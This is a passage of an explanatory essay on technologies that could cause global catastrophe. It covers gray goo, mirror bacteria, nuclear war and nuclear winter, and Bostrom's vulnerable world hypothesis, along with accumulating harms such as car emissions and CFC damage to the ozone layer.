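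Joy quoted this warning in 2000 and made it famous. He thought Drexler had underestimated the danger and that some of Drexler's safeguards were naive. He expected a breakthrough within about 20 years that would make such machines possible, but it has still not happened. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that it never would, because atoms are too sticky and too crowded for tiny mechanical fingers to place one by one. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that enzymes already assemble molecules precisely inside every living cell.

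In his 2000 paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, Robert Freitas, who works on medical uses of nanotechnology, examined how much energy self-replicating nanomachines would need if they did work. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as machinery takes a lot of energy, which ends up as heat. Assuming about 100 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas estimated that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need some 20 months to consume the living world. Faster machines would give off more heat and be easier to notice.

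He concluded that people who kept watch could detect every version he examined early enough to respond. His timescale of many months, rather than Drexler's days, is reassuring, but a good outcome still depends on somebody watching and having a defence that works on machines nobody has yet built.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler himself made the more important argument in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which was that nobody would need a free-living replicator to make things with nanotechnology. A desktop-sized factory could do the work better, with specialised machines fixed in place and conveyor belts to carry parts between them. It would use chemicals and power that people supplied, and it could not move about, feed on leaves or evolve. Such a factory might well produce the parts for another, and the number of factories could double quickly. But this would be mass production, as with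 hammers, because people would have to choose to run each factory.

This makes an accident much less likely, since it removes the main reason to build anything that could escape. It does not prevent somebody from building a dangerous replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler accepted this and wanted governments to ban such devices, but they thought the devices would be very hard to build and of little use to anyone. They considered more ordinary new weapons a bigger problem. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded the same year that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators. Drexler also said that year that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

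### Mirror-image bacteria

Living cells already copy themselves, as Drexler's machines would have to, so a dangerous organism requires fewer assumptions than gray goo. But ordinary bacteria face viruses, predators, rivals and immune systems. Since late 2024, many biologists have worried about a hypothetical kind of bacteria that might escape most of these threats.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

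*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned that mirror bacteria could do unprecedented harm. Most of the 38 scientists who wrote it were sceptical of the danger when they began, and some had long hoped to create such bacteria. Their argument is easiest to follow as a comparison of births and deaths, which is how *Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026) explains the spread of any bacterium. A population grows only if births outpace deaths, that is, if R is above 1.

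Mirror cells would probably die unusually rarely. Viruses that infect bacteria are the most common cause of bacterial death, according to Cooper and Sweere, and they could not reproduce inside a mirror cell. Many microscopic predators would have trouble finding or digesting one, and most of the antibiotics that other microbes produce might not harm it. All of these attacks depend on molecules that fit together, and a reversed molecule fits poorly, like a right hand in a left-handed glove.

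The immune systems of people, animals and plants also recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up, a step that normally comes before an immune response, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to detect mirror bacteria, they might multiply until their numbers alone did serious harm, even without toxins.

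Much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness. John Glass, one of the 38 scientists, told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that many of them had at first expected mirror bacteria to starve outside a laboratory. They changed their minds after concluding that nature contains enough of these nutrients to keep mirror bacteria alive. Cooper and Sweere agree that a poor diet would very likely slow growth, but an organism with few enemies can reproduce slowly and still increase in number.

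An ordinary epidemic dies out as people become scarce, which protects the last survivors. Mirror bacteria would also lack this limitation, because they would not depend on people. Those living in soil and water could infect people again and again, and could damage crops and wild plants even where nobody was ill. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

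That possibility is frightening, but it is not a prediction of extinction. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) summarises the warning as one of an existential threat, while RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* calls the creation of mirror life a possible global catastrophic risk. RAND's description seems safer, because calling the threat existential would require explaining why no community with clean food and water could survive even long enough to develop better defences.

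#### Objections and replies

The argument's weakest point is that nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. At a meeting convened by the British government in January 2025, experts said that reversed handedness might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also stop it from doing some of the things that cause disease, such as invading cells. Nobody knew how these effects would balance, according to the meeting notes in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025).

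Cooper and Sweere accept that the special tools ordinary germs use to attach to tissue and invade it would probably fail in mirror form, but argue that a bacterium would not need them if it could enter through a wound and grow unopposed. They compare this with two rare inherited disorders that each disable one part of the immune system. At least 40 per cent of patients die, even with aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably get past more of the immune system than either disorder disables. They admit the comparison is imperfect. Neither is neutral, since Cooper co-wrote the 2024 warning and Sweere works for a fund that promotes discussion of the danger.

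Imperiale and Casadevall, who did not sign the warning, are more independent. They point out that the immune system has some defence against mirror organisms. Some ordinary bacteria have mirror-form amino acids in their outer coats, and a vaccine made with such material has produced antibodies. They also say mirror microbes could already exist unnoticed, since scientists cannot grow most microbes in a laboratory. If so, other life may be able to cope with them. But they have no evidence that such microbes exist, doubt that the partial immune response would be enough, and still conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

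Other objections are about timing. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". The experts at the British meeting thought they were at least decades away and perhaps impossible. Adamala and colleagues estimated at least a decade, and Cooper and Sweere think somebody could plausibly create mirror bacteria within the next few decades. These estimates overlap. People who seem to disagree about a danger may only disagree about what to do while it is still some years off, as *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* observes of an older dispute about AI.

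A few existing antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria in infected patients. But antibiotics normally work together with the immune system, so a patient whose immune system did not respond would be much harder to cure. The British experts also noted that nobody could give antibiotics to a whole ecosystem. Many of the bacteria that reached a new place might die out, as one would expect from the arithmetic of R, but Cooper and Sweere think any population that took hold would be nearly impossible to remove.

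#### The position in 2025 and 2026

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Several American funders have since confirmed that they will not support such research, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In February 2026, the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* described catastrophic harm to people, animals, plants and the environment as plausible, but stressed that mirror life is still hypothetical.

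The United Nations' scientific advisory board reached a similar view. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. In its summary of the board's brief, United Nations University rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

Most of the people involved agree on this distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. A mirror protein can be a useful medicine because the body breaks it down slowly. Like a hammer, it cannot copy itself, so the amount that exists depends on how much people manufacture. The Government Office for Science notes warn that a ban on all mirror research would stop valuable work on drugs and materials, and Adamala and colleagues do not want new restrictions on mirror molecules that have nothing to do with making an organism.

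Experts agree less about how much anyone can learn in advance. The British experts thought people would not understand many of the risks unless someone created mirror life, which the 2024 warning was meant to prevent. Cooper and Sweere are more hopeful, because scientists have studied mirror molecules for decades and can test how immune systems and microbes react to them without building a cell. Such tests could show that one of the supposed weaknesses in natural defences is smaller than biologists fear. But they can't reproduce how a whole population would spread through soil, water and living hosts, so a reassuring result would lower the estimate of R without proving that it is below 1.

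## Weapons that do not replicate but could still devastate the world

A nuclear warhead cannot make another one, so R does not apply to it, and few people control any. Nine states had 12,187 warheads between them at the start of 2026, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor figures in Dnews' *«Καμπανάκι» για την αύξηση του αριθμού των πυρηνικών όπλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Nuclear weapons therefore lack both the wide distribution of hammers and the self-replication of viruses, yet almost every list of possible global catastrophes includes them. They are a better test of what makes a technology dangerous than asteroids, which also threaten humanity without replicating but are not a technology.

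### Where the scale comes from

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people. The 9,745 warheads available for use have the explosive power of about 135,000 such bombs, according to the same figures. Deaths would not rise in the same proportion, because much of a bigger bomb's extra energy hits buildings that a smaller one would have flattened anyway. But even the Hiroshima bomb did more than 100,000 times the harm of a fatal hammer blow.

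Armed forces could also use many warheads together. Somebody has to give the order, but one order can launch hundreds of missiles, and a government under attack has a strong reason to fire back before it loses its own missiles. Retaliation isn't self-replication, and the exchange has to end when the warheads run out, but that limit is not very reassuring while there are thousands of them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that, for the first time since 1972, no binding limits apply to these arsenals.

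A nuclear war could also harm countries that took no part in it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, explains how. The heat of an explosion can start fires kilometres away. If a city contains enough fuel, these fires may merge into a firestorm, and the rising hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the world. It blocks sunlight, so the land cools, rainfall changes and harvests shrink. Nuclear weapons can therefore cause global harm without replicating.

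The number of people who would starve is much less certain. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites a 2022 study which estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. It also cites a 2019 study that predicted less soot and milder effects.

Most researchers agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that they disagree about whether burning cities would send that much soot so high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their conclusions, though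 he accepts that neither side is politically neutral. He may be right, but showing that scientists are biased would not settle how high the soot would rise.

The doubts about the fires are reasonable. The National Academies warn that past city fires may be a poor guide to future ones because building materials have changed, and that a blast can put out flames as well as start them. Their committee found that many older studies assumed far more warheads than countries now have, and that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but it did no modelling and left out radioactive fallout, so its review gives no death toll. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the same questions in 2027.

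The death toll would also depend on how people responded. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research into foods that could make up for failed harvests. Governments that had prepared to produce and share these foods might prevent many of the deaths in the worst estimates.

### Could a nuclear war cause extinction?

Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. To cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to do this directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the RAND researchers cited earlier also consider nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction and see pandemics as a bigger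 threat.

A commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet sounded more alarmed in October 2026, listing nuclear war among the dangers that could threaten humanity's survival by 2100, although it rated the likelihood as low, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026). The three assessments are compatible, since a threat can be possible but unlikely.

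In 2002 Bostrom thought that an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been existential. Civilisation could have collapsed, and he wasn't sure that people living in stone-age conditions would be any harder to wipe out than other animals. He thought a smaller war, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not be existential, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential, though it might be terminal for the cities most likely to be targeted.

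His conclusion about the smaller war still seems right, but the famine research suggests that the harm might spread beyond the region. Two billion deaths would exceed the combined population of India and Pakistan, so many of the victims would live elsewhere. Nuclear weapons are therefore strong evidence that a technology can cause a global catastrophe without replicating, but much weaker evidence that it can cause extinction.

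### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if bombs had been easy to make. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

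Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would spread the idea further. A government might close every physics department, but some of the expelled students would work out why, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. No one could collect all the world's glass and metal either. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity.

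The story assumes what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the world as it is now. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. They also have no reliable way to solve global problems together, particularly when their own security is at stake. People and governments have widely varying motives, and a few of these actors would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them too. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

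Easy nukes illustrate what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes "civilizational devastation" extremely likely. He defines such devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output lasting over a decade.

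Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Even killings on the scale of the Rwandan genocide in every country at once would fall short of it. But Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a danger would justify drastic changes in policing and world government, and he thinks something less than extinction could.

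His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

The world's nuclear arsenals belong to a different type in his scheme, in which a few powerful actors have reasons to use weapons that most people could never obtain. The motives of a few governments therefore matter more than the number of people with access. During a crisis, for instance, each side may want to strike first for fear that the other will. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while some scholars think the chance of such a war has always been very low.

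### Access, willingness and harm per use

With easy nukes, by contrast, the number of people with access matters a great deal. The expected number of deaths over a given period is

deaths = people with access × share willing to attack × share of attempts that succeed × harm per use

Suppose a billion people have access to a weapon, one in ten million is willing to use it to kill, and every attempt succeeds. That gives 100 attacks. If each attack kills one person, as with a hammer, 100 people die. If each kills 100,000, the total is 10 million.

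| Weapon | People with access | Share willing | Share that succeed | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | All | 1 | 100 |
| Easy bomb | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | All | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Easy bomb, with defences | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | Half | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Easy bomb, more people willing | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | All | 100,000 | 100 million |
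| Bomb that few can make | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | All | 100,000 | 100 |

The last row shows how much access matters. If only 10,000 people could make the bomb and they were no more violent than anybody else, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, the same as for hammers, though it would come from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a single attack that killed 100,000 people, with no deaths otherwise. The second row has the same bomb, so wide distribution alone raises the expected toll from 100 to 10 million.

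People who reply to the hammer analogy are right that wide distribution alone does not make something an existential risk, but distribution still matters because it multiplies the harm one use can do. One use of a hammer can do very little harm, so hammers are a poor basis for general conclusions about access.

The attackers in this calculation would not need to work together. Bostrom points out that hundreds of people who had never met could each destroy a city, whereas one person could hardly carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. If the attackers acted independently, there would usually be between 80 and 120 attacks in the second row, so the toll would be about as predictable as the toll from hammers, but 100,000 times larger. In practice the attacks probably would not be independent, because news of the first would spread the idea.

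Ten million deaths would be only about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, far below Bostrom's threshold. Even 500 ruined cities with a million dead in each would mean 500 million deaths, or about 6 per cent, which is still below it. His scenario would count as civilizational devastation only if the explosions were much larger or the economy collapsed as people abandoned the remaining cities. Such a collapse seems quite likely after a few hundred attacks, and so many burning cities might also put soot into the stratosphere.

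Bostrom also describes weapons that are harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, he expects somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years. A technology can therefore be a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes moderate harm extremely easy to cause, or extreme harm only moderately easy.

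### Would anyone do it?

The simplest objection is that very few people want to kill on this scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that groups willing to cause a global catastrophe are probably rare, but gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to wipe out everyone except its own few thousand members. It tried to make an anthrax weapon, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The cult wanted to kill millions but could not make weapons good enough to do so.

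Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. This is a guess, and it is hard to check because people seldom attempt what they know they can't do. As a rough comparison, the United States had roughly 70 homicides with four or more victims in 2023, or about one for every five million people. Most of those killers probably had particular victims in mind and would not have wanted to destroy a city. But some people who have never killed anyone might use a bomb for extortion, out of political hatred or, as Bostrom suggests, just to see what would happen.

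The objection would succeed only if the share of people willing to use such a bomb were extremely small. If a billion people could build one, and just one in a billion were willing to use it, there would still be an average of one attack the size of Hiroshima.

Halving the number of willing people would halve the expected deaths in the examples above. However, Bostrom estimates that it would cut the risk of devastation from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how powerful such a technology would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the number of willing people from 1,000 to 500 would then prevent devastation only if the number needed lay between 500 and 1,000, which has a probability of log₁₀(2)/4, or about 7.5 per cent.

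### Could defences keep up?

People would respond to such attacks, and better policing or technology might stop most of them. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. His optimism has historical support. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023), who takes such dangers seriously, accepts that people have usually learned to control new technologies in the end, as with asbestos, leaded fuel and air travel, though often after too much harm.

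In those cases people could learn from early failures because no single failure was enormous. The more harm each use can do, the more reliable a defence has to be. A defence that stops 99 of every 100 attempts would reduce the expected toll from easy bombs from 10 million to 100,000, which would be a great success. But if one release of a germ could kill billions, the same defence could still leave billions dead by letting a single attempt through.

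Defences may also lag behind weapons. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unprotected mouse and, Bostrom notes, half of the vaccinated ones. In his later paper he accepts that an affordable defence can close a vulnerability, but thinks there may never be one against nuclear explosions. Threats of punishment would not stop people willing to die, and nobody could restrict access to glass and batteries.

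For dangers like these, Bostrom thinks states might need to watch everyone closely enough to catch anybody preparing an attack. He imagines people wearing cameras and microphones around their necks, with computers monitoring the recordings. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. But he admits that it could help despots stay in power, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. Critics like Hanson have good reason to worry that such surveillance might do lasting harm even if the danger never appeared.

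### Does an easy weapon exist?

Nobody knows of a weapon that is as powerful as a nuclear bomb and can be made from household materials. More than 80 years after the first atomic explosion, nuclear bombs still require fissile material that is hard to produce, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. Bostrom says that humanity was lucky in this respect, though luck may not be the whole explanation. Releasing that much energy may always require rare materials or large factories, but nobody has proved this.

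Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for instructions so simple and cheap to follow that almost anyone could use them to destroy the world. He has asked many people whether such recipes could exist. Some can't imagine one, but he reports that quite a few scientists with a broad knowledge of technology find the idea plausible, perhaps because they know how unlikely fire or nuclear fission would have seemed before people discovered them.

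Nielsen considers ice-nine, an invented form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. He is only partly reassured by the argument that, if ice-nine were possible, it would have formed by chance in the oceans long ago. The argument suggests that ice-nine won't form by accident soon, but a person might be able to make a fairly simple arrangement of molecules on purpose even if it was too unlikely ever to have formed by chance.

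Nielsen also observes that the most convincing evidence for a recipe for ruin would be the recipe itself, which no responsible person would publish. So the lack of public examples is weaker evidence against such recipes than it would be against a harmless invention. But the same reasoning could explain the lack of evidence for almost any imaginary weapon, so it isn't a reason to think that one exists.

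Bostrom's thought experiment shows that access can matter even if the weapon is hypothetical, because the arithmetic would be the same for anything that let one person kill 100,000. But anyone who claims that a particular technology is dangerous in this way has to show that it could do that much harm and that large numbers of people could use it.

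## Everyday products that damage the whole planet

Some household products have damaged the whole planet through billions of uses that each did too little harm to measure, whereas a weapon that kills 100,000 people at a time needs only a few users to cause a catastrophe. Refrigerators and spray cans thinned the ozone layer, and cars are helping to warm the climate. These examples show that ordinary technologies can do harm on a world scale even when they don't copy themselves and hardly anyone who buys them means any harm.

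The harm comes from accumulation, the build-up of many small contributions in something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere.

### How small contributions build up

Suppose people release E tonnes of a gas every year, and each tonne stays in the air for L years on average before natural processes remove it. If S is the amount in the air at a given time, S grows by E each year and shrinks by S/L. It stops growing when the two are equal, which happens when

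S = E × L

The final amount depends as much on how long the gas lasts as on how much people release. The table shows what happens if they release a million tonnes a year for 50 years and then stop.

| Average lifetime | In the air after 50 years | Still there 50 years after releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 19,000 tonnes | None |
| One year | 1 million tonnes | Practically none |
| 100 years | 39 million tonnes | 24 million tonnes |

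Soot in the lower atmosphere lasts about a week, so little of it builds up and the air clears soon after a fire goes out. If a gas that lasts a century is released steadily, its concentration is still rising after 50 years, and more than half of what has built up by then will remain 50 years after the releases stop.

Independence makes the toll from hammers predictable, but it doesn't protect against harm that accumulates. Millions of drivers can decide separately whether to go out, and their total exhaust will be thin-tailed and easy to forecast, but the gas will still build up if it stays in the air. A population soon recovers from scattered deaths, whereas the atmosphere is still recovering from one release of a long-lived gas when the next arrives.

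Wide distribution therefore matters a great deal for harms that accumulate. Leaks from a few hundred million refrigerators would affect the ozone layer, even though a single refrigerator could leak for centuries without affecting it.

### The two harms of a car

Cars do one kind of harm that accumulates and another, deaths in crashes, that doesn't. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths at 1.16 million in 2025, or nearly 3,200 a day. *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually* (Adhiambo, 2026) reports a higher figure for 2023, from the Global Burden of Disease study. The difference probably comes mostly from the methods, since road deaths seldom change that much in two years. Both totals include crashes without a car, and WHO says motorcyclists alone make up nearly a third of the dead.

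Each crash injures the people who are there and then ends, so a country can reduce its own road deaths by building safer roads and enforcing speed limits, whatever its neighbours do. The world's rate of road deaths fell by 21 per cent between 2011 and 2025, while the number of motor vehicles grew by more than a billion. WHO also reports that deaths fell by 36 per cent in its European region and rose by 17 per cent in its African region.

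Exhaust is different because the carbon dioxide from every car goes into the same atmosphere. A litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kilograms of it. The world has roughly 1.4 billion cars and vans, and if each burns about 1,100 litres of fuel a year, they emit 3.5 billion tonnes between them, or a little under a tenth of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45 °C. A year of driving therefore adds about

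(3.5 ÷ 1,000) × 0.45 °C ≈ 0.0016 °C

With the IPCC's likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C, the answer is between about 0.001 and 0.002 °C. This estimate leaves out emissions from making cars and refining their fuel.

Nobody could feel such a small change, and one car's share of it is about a trillionth of a degree. But the warming lasts for centuries, so each year's driving adds to the warming from earlier years. Thirty years of driving at today's rate would add about 0.05 °C. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from all sources, including cars, which by the same calculation adds almost 0.2 °C per decade.

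Car crashes and the warming caused by petrol cars need separate remedies. Switching to electric cars charged with clean power reduces emissions but doesn't stop cars from killing pedestrians, and preventing accidents doesn't stop petrol cars from warming the planet. A country that gives up petrol gets only a small part of the climate benefit, because the rest of the world shares it.

### Refrigerators, spray cans and the ozone layer

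Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. In the late 1920s a team led by the American engineer Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe replacement. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the vapour of one CFC and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays, as ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) describes.

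CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also makes them last a long time in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of one CFC over the Atlantic, far from any factory, and his measurements suggested that most of the gas ever made was still in the atmosphere.

#### The 1974 hypothesis

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what would eventually happen to the CFCs in the air. They found that rain did not wash CFCs out and that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down, so the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, which contains most of the world's ozone. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, and it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

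In a 1974 paper Molina and Rowland argued that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would split the CFCs and free their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen. It then gives up the stolen atom to a loose oxygen atom and is free to attack again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules in this way before it becomes part of a more stable compound. This is not self-replication, because the atom does not make more chlorine atoms. The number of chlorine atoms depends on how much CFC people have released.

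At first this was only a hypothesis, and manufacturers objected that nobody had observed a loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but refrigerators and air conditioners kept using the gases. Scientists kept revising their estimates of the eventual loss, and by 1984 an American review had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent, which made the problem look less urgent.

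#### The ozone hole

In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay had been falling steeply every spring, and that by 1984 about 40 per cent of it was missing. No model had predicted this. An American satellite had also recorded low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors.

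The models had left out the clouds that form in the Antarctic stratosphere in the extreme cold of winter. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the ozone treaties, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps cold air over the continent, where the clouds form and amplify the destruction of ozone. Stable chlorine compounds on the surface of the cloud particles turn into forms that attack ozone as soon as the sun returns in spring.

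The models had described ordinary accumulation correctly, but the damage did not stay in proportion to the amount of gas. A steady build-up caused a sudden change in one part of the world. Even a well-understood build-up can therefore have surprising effects, and people discovered this one only because someone had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s.

#### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the gases, on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. The clearest evidence that chlorine was causing the hole came from research flights over Antarctica, but scientists announced the results only after diplomats had agreed on the treaty's text. The treaty at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Its members soon made it stricter, and production for most uses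 ended in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

Substitutes were available, relatively few companies made the gases, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and still do. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on a budget of $695 million for this aid from 2027 to 2029. The Secretariat also says that the world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

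The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. It also cites the official 2022 assessment, according to which ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if policies do not change. The next full assessment, due at the end of 2026 according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may revise these dates. ABC Audio already gives the 2070s for the recovery of the ozone hole.

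The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single season is a poor guide to the trend. In 2025 the greatest loss of ozone was more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 the hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, not new pollution. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, told the agency that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000.

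The treaty exempts gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that both assumptions were wrong. The use of these gases as raw materials grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to a summary in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery outside the tropics and polar regions by about seven years, to 2073. Without the delay, the study's date would be about 2066, so it evidently measures recovery differently from the assessment that gave 2040.

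Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), an early substitute for CFCs, do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so the switch moved part of the harm to the climate. In 2016, governments agreed to reduce HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. By comparison, all the world's cars would add about 0.12 °C by then if they kept emitting at today's rate.

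#### Which of the three properties did CFCs have?

CFCs did not replicate, but their release was irreversible because nobody could collect the gas once it had left the can. The ozone layer can recover, but only over many decades, which is too late for people who have already developed skin cancer from the extra ultraviolet light.

Before 1974, nobody knew that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, so nobody could have tried to stop it. After that, governments could end the releases, but they couldn't stop the damage from gas already in the air. Even a complete ban in 1985 would have left an ozone hole for decades.

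CFCs harmed the whole planet even though they did not self-replicate and had the other two properties only in part. Nuclear weapons can also do global harm without replicating, but they do enormous harm per use, unlike a spray can, which does almost none.

### Global harm or existential harm?

Bostrom classes the thinning of the ozone layer as a global but endurable harm. That is true of the thinning that occurred, partly because people acted to limit it. In 2009 Newman and his colleagues modelled a world in which production of CFCs and similar gases had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 in that model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone, and the summer sun at middle latitudes could burn fair skin in about five minutes.

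People could probably have survived even that by covering up and staying indoors at midday, but crops and wild animals could not have protected themselves that way. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that the damage could have been much worse if the chemical industry had happened to build its products on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought there might then have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anybody understood the cause.

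#### The case that extreme warming could be existential

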